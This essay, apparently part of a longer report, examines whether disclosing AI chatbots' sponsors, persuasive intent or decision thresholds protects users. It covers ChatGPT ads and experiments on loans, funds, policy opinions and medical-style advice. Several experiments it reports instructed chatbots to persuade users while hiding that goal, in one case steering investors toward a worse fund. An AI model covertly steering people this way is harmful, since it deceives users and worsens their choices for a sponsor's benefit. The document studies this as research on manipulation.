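In all these tests, the sponsor's interest reached the model that wrote the answer. The companies that run the major chatbots say they keep the two apart. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to logged-in adults in the United States who use ChatGPT's free tier or Go, its cheapest subscription. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers and will be clearly labeled and separate from them. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and, if users allow it, to their past chats. It said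 at the launch that no ads would appear near sensitive topics such as health and politics. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), one language model reads the conversation to suggest suitable ads, while a separate system writes the reply.

ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly. By October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

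Qiu and Mei describe other companies' policies as of May 2026. Microsoft's Copilot places ads below the answer and explains how they relate to the conversation. Google shows ads above, below and, in some countries, inside AI Overviews. Perplexity says that advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products. Meta may use conversations with its AI to personalize ads across its platforms, but its official documents do not mention paid placement in the AI's answers. Anthropic says that Claude will have no ads and that advertisers will not influence its answers.

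If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT's ads are closer to the neutral chatbot in the books experiments than to the persuasive one, so the 61% figure does not apply to them. A newer format may be closer to the labelled persuasive chatbot. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September, announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let users who click on an ad talk to an agent sponsored by the business. Unlike participants in the experiments, though, these users have chosen to talk to a seller.

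An auditor might be able to check whether ads influence ChatGPT's answers, which users cannot do from their own conversations. OpenAI lets people on the free tier turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages. An auditor could put the same shopping questions to free accounts with and without ads, and count how often advertisers' products appear in the answers. To reliably detect an increase from 30% to 40%, the auditor would need about 360 answers from each group. This comparison would not detect influence that came from training, because it would affect both groups equally.

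## Telling users about the advisor's interest or intent

Few users will audit a chatbot, so most depend on what someone tells them about it. A provider could tell users that they are talking to an AI, that somebody profits from their decision, or that the chatbot has instructions to steer them towards a particular answer. Experiments published in 2026 tested all three disclosures, with very different results.

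### The UK experiment

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two disclosures with no disclosure in a preregistered experiment. Between 26 and 31 July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. The researchers drew the policies from an earlier British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, favouring those on which a chatbot had changed people's minds most. They instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to win support for the policy with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to six rounds.

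One group got no disclosure. A second group saw a card with the European Union's "AI generated" badge and a sentence explaining that they were about to talk to a chatbot, not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the conversation. The third group saw the same card with added text that began "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The text then described which position the chatbot would argue for, what kind of arguments it would use, and that it had been instructed to hide its purpose. The card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, and the banner repeated that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion.

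| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift towards the policy (points) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Correctly recalled the disclosure | – | 97.8% | 79.1% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot in writing | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The AI label made practically no difference. After adjusting for people's initial views, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated its effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −2 to 2. Almost everyone noticed the label, but they learned nothing new from it. Even without a label, 98% of participants knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of the unlabelled group falsely remembered seeing one.

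Adding the intent disclosure cut the shift by 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval: 4.4 to 9.3), and the estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60 policies. People who knew the chatbot's intent rated the conversation as more manipulative and looked harder for flaws in the arguments, though they were not clearly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages, so they had not simply stopped listening. They found the methods of the campaign the chatbot supposedly worked for less acceptable, and favoured stronger penalties for organizations that use such methods.

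Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the whole addition at once, so they cannot tell whether people reacted to the goal, the method or the order to conceal it. The order to conceal may have mattered a good deal, because participants who saw no disclosure already somewhat suspected persuasion. They averaged about 4.6 on a seven-point scale of awareness that the chatbot was trying to influence them, and the intent disclosure raised this by only about 0.6. Some people may also have reported less change than they felt, since people can be reluctant to admit that a chatbot changed their mind after a warning that it would try. The experiment cannot rule this out, because it measured only stated opinions. It also cannot show whether the warning would still work on someone who had seen it many times.

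### What Article 50 requires

Two days after the experiment ended, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. It exempts certain law-enforcement systems and cases where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "obvious" narrowly. Under them, the exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers but not a customer-service chatbot.

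According to the guidelines, the notice should help people avoid relying too much on AI and calibrate their trust, but it only has to tell them that they are interacting with an AI. The AI label in the UK experiment gave people the same information, which 98% of them did not need, and it did not change the chatbot's influence.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, should also disclose on whose behalf they act. A campaign's agent would therefore have to name the campaign but would not have to disclose its instructions. The Commission also expects repeated reminders where people are more easily misled, such as in financial and health advice. But these would only repeat that the advisor is an AI, so a patient could receive several without learning that it favours tests.

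Other EU laws address the advisor's interest more directly. According to the guidelines, consumer law separately prohibits misleading omissions about the main characteristics of a product or service. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a 2024 regulation that requires political advertisements to name their sponsor and explain how they use personal data to target people. The regulation does not cover chatbots, but they suggest it as a model for rules that would.

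### A bank's disclosed interest in the worse fund

Disclosing the advisor's interest did not help in an experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. Participants chose between two funds, one of which left the investor with less money than the other whatever the market did.

Investors first decided how much of 100 units to put into a fund in each of six periods. Then they chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, and the other took 6 units and 3%. For a payment of x, the final values are therefore in the ratio

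(x − 2) × 0.91 to (x − 6) × 0.97.

The fund that charges 2 units per payment is better for payments of up to 66 units, and the other is better from 67 units. For a payment of 50 units, the first fund gives 43.7 and the second gives 42.7, before the index's return. The index multiplies both figures by the same amount, so neither luck nor attitude to risk can change which fund is better.

The chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, had instructions to promote a randomly chosen fund and never to mention this. In one version it was simply an AI advisor. In another it came from the investor's bank, and investors were told that a participant playing the bank would receive a bonus "the size of which depends on your choice of fund provider". Investors with a human advisor got the same information about that advisor. The table shows how many investors chose the better fund.

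| Source of advice | When it promoted the better fund | When it promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Human without professional training, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |

Without any advice, 63.7% chose the better fund, so the chatbot cut good choices by almost 30 percentage points when it promoted the worse one. Presenting it as the bank's chatbot made no detectable difference. The two versions differed by 0.8 points, with a standard error of 4, so the disclosure might have protected as many as eight or nine people in a hundred. An effect as large as in the UK experiment, where disclosure halved the chatbot's influence, is very unlikely. Greubel and colleagues ran the versions on different days, so the groups may have differed, but adjusting for age, education and financial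 knowledge changed the results little.

Bad advice swayed even people who would have chosen well alone. Among investors who paid in at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only 47.9% did when the bank's chatbot promoted the other fund.

Human advisors had less influence, but GPT-5 mini may have argued better. There was also no group whose human advisor had an undisclosed interest, so we can't tell whether people discount a human's disclosed interest more than a chatbot's. In a small additional group, self-reported financial professionals had more influence than the untrained advisors when they promoted the worse fund, and only 38.4% of their clients chose the better one.

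### A warning that the chatbot leans the other way

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether warnings of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive. They measured agreement with an economic misconception on a scale from 0 to 4. With no warning, a conversation with ChatGPT lowered agreement by 1.20 points. The drop was 0.93 points when people first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. With the strongest warning, it was 0.86 points, 28% smaller than with no warning. In that version, people also read about the political donations and remarks of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. A general warning that AI systems can be biased, which didn't say in which direction, had no detectable effect.

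The researchers told Republicans that ChatGPT's training data leaned left and told Democrats that it leaned right. The facts about Altman were true in both versions, since he has given money to both sides, but ChatGPT can hardly lean against both parties at once. The warnings still reduced persuasion in both groups, so participants were reacting to a suspicion that the researchers could have raised in either direction, rather than to reliable knowledge of how the chatbot was biased.

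The misconceptions were beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The chatbot had instructions not to invent evidence. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning. Suspicion led those who read that warning to write and argue more, but in these conversations the extra effort mostly helped them keep a mistaken belief.

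### Why some disclosures worked and others did not

| What people learned | When they learned it | Effect on the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | Just before and throughout | None detectable |
| It has instructions to promote a stated position and hide this | Just before and throughout | Cut by half |
| Its bank earns a bonus that depends on the choice | In the general instructions | None detectable |
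| AI can be biased, direction not given | Just before | None detectable |
| It leans towards the other party | Just before | Cut by 23 to 28% |

The wording may be one explanation. Both disclosures that reduced persuasion indicated which way to correct the advice. Someone who knows only that an advisor is biased has no reason to adjust its advice upwards rather than downwards. Investors could have worked out the direction, since a bank's chatbot probably recommends the fund that pays the bank, but that takes an extra step of reasoning. Direction cannot be the whole explanation, because the "Sponsored" labels in the books experiment identified which products the chatbot favoured and still had no clear effect.

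Timing may matter as much. The UK participants read about the chatbot's intent immediately before the conversation and saw a reminder on the screen throughout. Investors read about the bonus on a long page of instructions, before they decided how much to invest or encountered the chatbot. The comprehension questions that followed did not cover the bonus, so some investors may never have taken in the disclosure. The result would be the same whether investors missed the disclosure or noticed it and ignored it.

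The stakes were low in all three experiments. Picking the worse fund cost an investor nine pence or less on average, calculated from the experiment's fees and returns, while the bank's bonus was £2.50. People might be more careful with their own savings, but low stakes cannot explain why investors resisted less than the UK participants, who had no money at stake.

Another possible explanation is that opinions are easier to protect from influence than choices. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's argument about immigration can keep their existing opinion, while someone choosing between two unfamiliar funds has no earlier preference to keep. This is conjecture, and one reason to doubt it is that investors who usually chose well without advice also followed the chatbot. An experiment could test these explanations together by showing investors a card like the British one, stating that the chatbot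 has instructions to make them choose a particular fund.

### What disclosure does to human advisors

Another reason for doubt is that disclosure can change the advice itself, as research on human advisors has found. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. An advisor who had inspected the jar more closely suggested a figure. Some advisors were paid more when people's estimates were higher. When they had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24.

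The estimators were more sceptical when they knew about the conflict, with an average estimate about $6 below the advice instead of $3. But the advice had risen by $4, so the estimates still went up. Disclosure left the advisors better off and the people they advised worse off. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisors may inflate their advice to offset the discounting they expect, as in the Crawford–Sobel game, and may also feel free to exaggerate once the listener has had fair warning.

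Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people trusted advice less after an advisor disclosed a conflict of interest, yet felt more pressure to follow it. Refusing might look like accusing the advisor of dishonesty, and some people felt they should help the advisor earn the money. The pressure was weaker when someone else made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A patient who follows a doctor's recommendation after such a disclosure may therefore trust the doctor less than one who heard no disclosure.

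### How disclosing a bias can reduce communication

Disclosing an advisor's bias can do harm even when the user reasons perfectly. Li and Madarász (2008), in *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts*, compared advisors whose bias the user knows with advisors who can keep it hidden. They found that in many cases both the advisor and the user do better when the bias stays hidden.

For example, suppose the advisor in a Crawford–Sobel game has a bias of 0.3, which is equally likely to be towards too much caution or too little. If the user knows the direction, the advisor can convey nothing, because the bias is above the limit of 0.25. The user then chooses 0.5 whatever the advisor says, with a typical error of 0.29.

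If only the advisor knows the direction of its bias, two messages can convey some information. The overcautious advisor says "high" whenever the state is above 0.2, and the complacent one says it only above 0.8. A user who hears "low" should choose 0.34, the average state across both kinds of advisor, and one who hears "high" should choose 0.66. The midpoint of these actions, 0.5, is exactly what the overcautious advisor wants at a state of 0.2 (0.2 + 0.3) and the complacent one at 0.8 (0.8 − 0.3), so neither has a reason to move its boundary. The user's typical error falls to 0.24, and the advisor's average loss falls from 0.173 to 0.090. This happens because the user cannot tell which way to correct and so takes the advisor's words closer to face value.

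### Which of these effects apply to software

Li and Madarász's result depends on the advisor adapting to what the user knows. A chatbot that adds a fixed bias to its estimate, as most models did in the benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, would give the same report whether or not the user knew about the bias. Disclosing the bias would then let the user subtract it and recover the estimate, whereas the same disclosure would destroy information if the advisor were strategic.

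The exaggeration that Cain et al. observed also requires an advisor that reacts to the disclosure. The chatbot in the UK experiment could not react, because the researchers never told it which disclosure a participant had seen. The halving of its influence therefore reflects only how users responded. In ordinary use, a chatbot might learn about the disclosure from its instructions or from the user. A provider that saw its chatbot's influence fall could also write pushier instructions for the next version. Nobody has tested whether providers would do this, but it is the most likely way for the effect to reappear. The people who write the instructions may feel, as human advisors seem to, that exaggerating is acceptable once the customer has been warned.

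Embarrassment about refusing advice is probably weaker with a chatbot, because the user decides in private and the disclosure can appear on the screen outside the conversation. In the UK experiment, the share of people who openly disagreed doubled after the intent disclosure, the opposite of what social pressure would produce. The fund experiment is less clear, because a real participant stood to gain from the bank's bonus. Some investors may have followed the chatbot to do that person a favour, which would have hidden any increase in suspicion.

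Users' failure to discount advice enough carries over most clearly because it does not depend on the advisor. Greubel and colleagues chose the promoted fund at random, so the recommendation alone gave no information about which fund was better. Investors who ignored it would have chosen well about 64% of the time in both cases, instead of 90% and 35%.

Disclosure may do more good by changing how the provider behaves. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisors who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest more often avoided it when they would have to disclose it. The UK participants' support for penalties suggests that companies would also have a reason to avoid conflicts they had to disclose. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues for going beyond disclosure by giving companies that offer conversational advisors a fiduciary duty, a legal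 duty of loyalty to the client like the one lawyers have. A chatbot funded by payday lenders would at least have to disclose that funding when a user asked about loans, and it should decline to answer if the conflict were harmful enough. Greubel and colleagues propose a narrower rule that a financial firm should not let its chatbot recommend a dominated product unless the firm can document why the product suits that client.

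### Lower trust and better-placed trust

A disclosure can reduce a chatbot's influence without improving users' decisions. Users' trust is better placed if they follow bad advice less often but good advice about as often as before. If they follow both less often, they have only become more suspicious.

The fund experiment allows a rough calculation of when general suspicion would help. The chatbot without a disclosed interest raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. If a disclosure halved both effects and the chatbot promoted the better fund 80% of the time, the share of good choices would fall from 77% to 70%, because investors would lose more from doubting good advice than they gained from doubting bad advice. Halving the chatbot's influence would help only if it promoted the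 better fund less than about 55% of the time. Investors who saw the actual disclosure followed both kinds of advice about as often as those who didn't, so it neither helped nor harmed them.

By this standard, the political warning made people's trust less well placed in the conversations that DiGiuseppe and Robison studied, because all the advice pointed toward the economists' consensus. The warning might help against a chatbot that spreads falsehoods, but they did not test this. Participants who had read the strongest warning also trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less and were less willing to let one challenge their opinions again.

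The UK result is harder to judge. Unlike the political warning, the intent disclosure accurately described the chatbot, so people had good reason to discount what the chatbot told them. But 95.7% of its 12,681 factual claims counted as accurate in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's automated fact-check. Some discount was still right because the chatbot argued for only one side. Nobody knows whether people should have discounted it by half, because there was no standard for how far a well-informed person should have moved on each policy.

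The experiment's data could partly answer this question because the share of accurate claims varied by policy, from 83.5% to 99.3%. If the disclosure helped people judge the arguments, it should have reduced persuasion most where the claims were least accurate. If it reduced persuasion equally on every policy, people were probably discounting the speaker without looking more closely at the evidence.

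## Publishing the threshold, stating the probability or asking the user

Users who know whom a chatbot serves have a reason to doubt its advice, but they still need to know how likely the harm is and how bad each error would be for them to decide whether to follow it. A provider could publish its chatbot's threshold, which is the probability of harm at which it recommends acting. The provider could instead state the probability of harm and let users apply their own thresholds, or ask users how bad each error would be and apply their thresholds for them.

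The cough example shows how much each remedy could achieve if everyone reasoned perfectly. Suppose 100 people with that mix of risks rate the harm of a needless visit as 3 and the harm of a missed illness as 7. Their own threshold is then 30%, but Advisor A warns them at 5%.

| What happens | Total expected harm |
|---|---|
| Users follow all of A's advice | 71 |
| Users know the average risk behind A's "go" and "stay" | 61 |
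| Users know their own probability of illness | 31 |
| The advisor applies the users' threshold of 30% | 31 |

The second row assumes that the user knows more than A's published threshold. A user who knows only that A warns above 5% can conclude from a warning that the risk is above 5%, but it could be 6% or 60%. The people A tells to go have an average risk of 27%, so this user should stay at home. But suppose that only 5 of the 100 people had a 10% risk and 25 had a 60% risk. A would apply the same threshold and warn the same number of people, but their average risk would be 52%, and the user should go. A useful disclosure would therefore be something like "of 100 people who get this warning, about 27 turn out to be ill".

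Even that removes only a quarter of the avoidable harm, because A gives the same message to people at 10% and people at 60%. Stating the probability and asking the user would both remove all of it in theory, but each depends on different people and systems getting different things right.

### A disclosed threshold in loan decisions

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) compared disclosing thresholds with stating a probability. They recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real loan applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. Wrongly approving a loan therefore cost them as much as wrongly refusing one, so they should have approved any applicant who was more than 50% likely to repay on time. An AI model trained on past loans estimated that probability.

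| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

The specialists knew the threshold in each condition and could look up how the signal performed. They took the threshold into account, approving more of the applicants who passed it when it was higher. But with thresholds of 30% and 70%, they were about as accurate as they were without the AI. This was partly unavoidable, since "above 30%" covers both an applicant at 40%, who should be refused, and one at 90%, who should be approved.

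The comparison between the 50% threshold and the exact probability is more surprising, because the probability includes all the information in "above 50%" and more. Anyone who simply approved applicants above 50% would have been right 82% of the time. The specialists gave too much weight to their own reading of the application, although it added nothing to the AI's estimate. A specialist with a poor impression of an applicant might overrule a stated 55% but accept "above 50%", which also covers many stronger applicants.

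The threshold that worked matched how the specialists themselves weighed errors. The experiment therefore supports matching the threshold to the people being advised more than it supports telling them about a threshold that doesn't match.

### Two kinds of error that people treat as one

A provider could instead publish how often its chatbot raises a false alarm and how often it misses a real problem. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) studied how people interpret such error rates. Their 207 subjects at the University of Arkansas faced a known chance of drawing a black ball, which would cost them $20, and could pay $5 for protection. Before deciding, they could buy a hint from a cartoon gremlin chosen at random from a group. Some gremlins always told the truth, some always said "black" and some always said "white", so the make-up of the group determined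 the rates of false alarms and misses.

How much each error rate matters depends on how common the danger is. When the chance of a black ball is 10%, raising the false-alarm rate by 10 percentage points costs a user who follows the hints 45 cents on average (0.9 × 0.1 × $5). Raising the miss rate by 10 points costs only 15 cents (0.1 × 0.1 × $15, since a miss costs $20 but saves the $5 for protection). When the chance is 50%, the costs are 25 cents and 75 cents. Subjects should therefore have cared three times as much about false alarms as about misses in the first case, and the reverse in the second. But the price they offered fell by about the same amount for either error, however common black balls were.

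Ugarov and colleagues considered attitudes to risk, mistakes in updating beliefs and several other explanations, but concluded that many subjects did not distinguish the two errors. When asked how they had decided, 70 of 206 subjects mentioned the number or presence of dishonest gremlins, and some said they bought protection whenever there was a dishonest gremlin of either kind.

This habit would make it hard to choose between advisors A and B from published error rates. In the cough example, A raises a false alarm for 24% of healthy people and misses 8% of ill ones, while B raises a false alarm for 4% and misses 31%. Someone who adds up the two rates gets 32 for A and 35 for B and slightly prefers A. But among the 100 people, following A would cause a total harm of 71, compared with 31 for B.

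The same confusion can make people ignore a trustworthy reassurance. If a group contains only honest gremlins and gremlins that always say "black", a hint of "white" must be true. Yet 28% of subjects bought protection after such a hint, compared with 5% when all the gremlins were honest. Subjects overestimated the chance of a black ball by an average of 21 percentage points. People might likewise distrust a chatbot known for false alarms when it tells them to stay at home, even though its low threshold makes that advice more reliable.

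People may also judge an AI's accuracy on one subject by its accuracy on another. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people predicted how much water two fictional crops needed or delegated the predictions to an AI. When the AI made systematic errors on the harder crop, people delegated fewer predictions about the easier one, even though its predictions there were still the best possible. A provider that published separate figures for coughs and chest pain could not assume that users would keep them separate.

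### What people do with a probability

When an AI states a probability, users don't have to work backwards from error rates, but they can still use the probability badly. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) note in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* that decision-makers often struggle to tell from an AI's stated confidence when to trust it.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) compared ways of presenting an AI's probability in a fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, could look things up online, and earned money for accuracy. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers corrected its estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were in fact true. In the main test, each participant judged eight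 statements under each of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68.9% |
| Person sees the AI's exact probability | 72.3% |
| Person sees one of three probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides the clearer cases; person sees its probability in the rest | 74.9% |
| AI decides the clearer cases; person judges the rest without its estimate for each case | 74.7% |

Participants did clearly better when they saw the probability, but they would have done slightly better still by copying the AI, which was right 73.3% of the time. In an earlier round with 1,501 people, participants were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure. When it gave a probability of 50%, they were right about 62% of the time. But when it gave less than 33% or more than 69%, they would have done better to accept its answer.

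The main reason was participants' overconfidence in their own research, rather than distrust of the AI. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, though this had little effect on their accuracy.

The exact probability was no more useful than a version with three levels, in which participants saw 24%, 57% or 81%, the average for all statements in the same band. Unlike a bare threshold, each band therefore came with a probability. But the bands suited people for whom both errors were equally bad. The lowest band covered 0 to 40%, so a patient with a threshold of 30% could not tell from it whether to see a doctor.

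Neither this experiment nor the one with loan specialists tested the main advantage of a probability, which is that people with different thresholds can all use it. Both paid participants for accuracy, which gave everyone the same threshold of 50%. But they do show the main drawback, that someone who receives a probability can replace it with a worse estimate of their own. This drawback matters more as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o in their task, the best combination of person and AI would be hardly more accurate than the AI alone. The person could still contribute how much they mind each error.

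### Why a probability can still act as a recommendation

A chatbot that only states a probability may still push the user toward a particular choice. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, explain this with a model in which a mistake hurts more if the person made it against advice. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score may face more blame for a new crime than a judge who had no score. A patient may regret ignoring a warning more than never having received one.

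Suppose that a missed illness normally costs the user 7, but costs another 3 if the chatbot said "go". The user's threshold after a "go" then falls from 30% to

3 / (3 + 7 + 3) = 23%.

A user who knows that A's warnings imply an average risk of 27% should stay at home, but will now go, because the warning has changed both what the user believes and what they want to avoid.

McLaughlin and Spiess argue that a risk score can have the same effect, because people may read a high score as an implied recommendation. If the chatbot states a risk of 25% and the user takes this as a warning, the user will go, even though 25% is below their own threshold. The chatbot's wording could therefore matter, since "a 25% chance of serious illness" sounds more like a warning than "a 75% chance that this will clear up by itself", although both could describe the same case.

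In the model, an advisor can reduce the problem by less often giving the recommendation that people are reluctant to override. It can also say "don't know" or withhold its score when it is unsure. Withholding advice loses information, but it lets people use what they know without fear of going against a recommendation. This approach makes most sense for someone like a judge, who learns things in court that are not available to the algorithm. A patient at home often has little to add, and may need the probability most in a borderline case.

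The theory does not show how large the effect is. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Albright (2023), who found that recommendations changed how judges weighed risks in bail decisions. The fact-checkers and loan specialists, by contrast, followed the AI too little. They worked for small bonuses, and nobody would have blamed them for overruling it. Patients and doctors have more to fear from ignoring a warning, so those experiments are weak evidence that probabilities would be neutral in medicine.

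### Asking users how bad each error would be

If the user says how bad each kind of error would be and the advisor states the probability, neither has to guess what the other knows better. But people may not be able to say accurately how bad each error would be for them.

Ugarov and colleagues' subjects first decided, without any hint, whether to buy protection. Protection cost $5 and a black ball cost $20, so someone who cared only about average earnings would have bought it once the chance of a black ball passed 25%. But 61 subjects started buying it at a chance of 15% or less, while a smaller group waited until 30% or never bought it. One published threshold could not have suited them all, even though the sums of money were the same. About 30% of subjects also bought protection at one level of risk and then declined it at a higher one. Most of these inconsistencies involved a single step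 and may have been due to inattention.

People asked directly for a threshold may name one that differs from the one they use. Dreyfuss and Hoong asked their loan specialists at what score they would want the AI to say "yes". Many chose a figure above 50%, although their bonuses implied a threshold of 50%. Yet most of them approved loans when their own estimate of the chance of repayment was above 50% and refused loans when it was below. The researchers suggest the higher figures reflect training that teaches specialists to look for clearly good applicants.

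A more concrete question might work better: "How many needless visits to the doctor would you accept to avoid missing one illness like this?" An answer of n implies a threshold of

1 / (1 + n).

Someone who would accept two needless visits has a threshold of 33%, and someone who would accept 19 has a threshold of 5%. The answer often does not need to be precise. In the cough example, with its three risk groups, anyone who answers between one and eight should get the same advice, which is to go only if they are in the 60% group. The advisor could first check whether the user's answer would change its recommendation, and ask only if it would.

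An advisor could learn from a user's past decisions instead of asking. Dreyfuss and Hoong used each specialist's earlier choices to predict which form of AI signal would suit that person best. They estimate that about 45% of specialists would do better with a threshold other than 50%, and that matching signals to individuals would raise average accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. But all the specialists had the same payoffs, so the method corrects for how people misuse information, not for differences in what they value. With patients, the system would have to work out whether someone ignores warnings because they mind needless visits or because they misunderstand the risk.

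### Whether a model has a threshold at all

Publishing a threshold makes sense only if the model's choices follow one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions, some about how likely something was and others requiring a decision, such as whether to test a patient. They checked whether a single underlying degree of belief could explain all the answers.

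For the strongest models, the researchers could predict a model's answers to one type of question well from its answers to the other. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95. A single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were more likely to act when their belief was stronger, but the relationship was loose. A published threshold would therefore be little help in predicting what such a model will recommend in a given case.

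Smolin and Wilder also tested whether models apply a threshold they are given, and expressed each threshold in three ways. For a threshold of 33%, for example, they told the model to act above 33%, said that a miss was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet with two points to win and one to lose. Of the three models they examined in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed thresholds. The thresholds of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B shifted with the wording, and models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was presented as a bet. A user of such a model could describe the relative harm of misses and false alarms in two equivalent ways and get different advice.

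These results are more encouraging than those of the companion study by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in which models described their own error costs poorly. Both findings can be true because a model can follow a threshold without being able to report it. A provider that wants to publish its chatbot's threshold should therefore measure it from the chatbot's decisions instead of asking the chatbot.

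A model with a clear threshold can still give the same person different advice at different times. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, stating a probability after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a single case came from differences in the reasoning that preceded them. A patient near the threshold might be told "go" one day and "stay" the next. Averaging several estimates would make the advice more consistent.

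Developers' published rules for their models indicate some of the motives for caution, but they are a poor substitute for a measured threshold. OpenAI's Model Spec includes the goal of avoiding legal and reputational harm, so a user can infer that the company's interests may influence the advice. But that goal doesn't specify how high the risk of illness must be before ChatGPT should recommend a doctor, or show whether the trained model recommends one at that level of risk.

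### Training models to use stated costs

Small models, which a hospital or bank might run on its own computers, often fail to apply stated costs, but training can make them much better at it. Yamin and colleagues trained six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on the decision problems described earlier, such as whether to offer support to a student who may drop out.

Before training, when the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Adding payoffs to the prompt also shifted their probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. After training with written reasoning, the three most successful models made the wrong decision for their stated probability less than 2% of the time when the costs appeared in a familiar form. They made more errors with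 kinds of payoff they had not seen in training, such as bets or insurance contracts.

The models also learned to detect when a cost was missing, which an advisor would need to do before asking the user for it. Without training or written reasoning, they correctly identified which costs they had been given in only 11 to 43% of cases. After training, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%. But models trained both to detect missing costs and to make the decision became worse at the decision. Yamin and colleagues therefore combined two models, one to check whether both costs were present and another to make the decision when they were. This system handled 88 to 99% of cases correctly for five of the six models.

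Yamin and colleagues tested yes-or-no decisions with costs written into the prompt. They measured whether the decisions matched the models' own probabilities, not whether those probabilities were accurate. No human users took part. In a real conversation, the model would also have to ask for the missing cost in a way people could answer, and interpret the reply.

### Learning the risk first and applying the costs afterwards

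A developer might prefer to build caution into the model by penalizing misses more heavily than false alarms during training. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that this can make a model worse even by the developer's own standard. They trained image-recognition models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, assuming a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm. They applied this weighting to one version during training. They trained the other with all errors weighted equally, then adjusted its predictions to reflect the 99-to-1 weighting.

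They then scored both versions with misses counting 99 times as much. The version with the later adjustment had a 7% lower average loss, and its worst result in five training runs was better than the other version's best. The later adjustment also reduced the loss for three other chest conditions by 1 to 6%. The final diagnoses improved less, by about 6% for pneumonia and 2% for a collapsed lung on the researchers' measure, and not at all for the other two conditions.

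The explanation is that the costs affect what the model learns as well as how it decides. If q is the true probability of pneumonia, a model that counts misses 99 times as heavily does best to report

99q / (99q + 1 − q).

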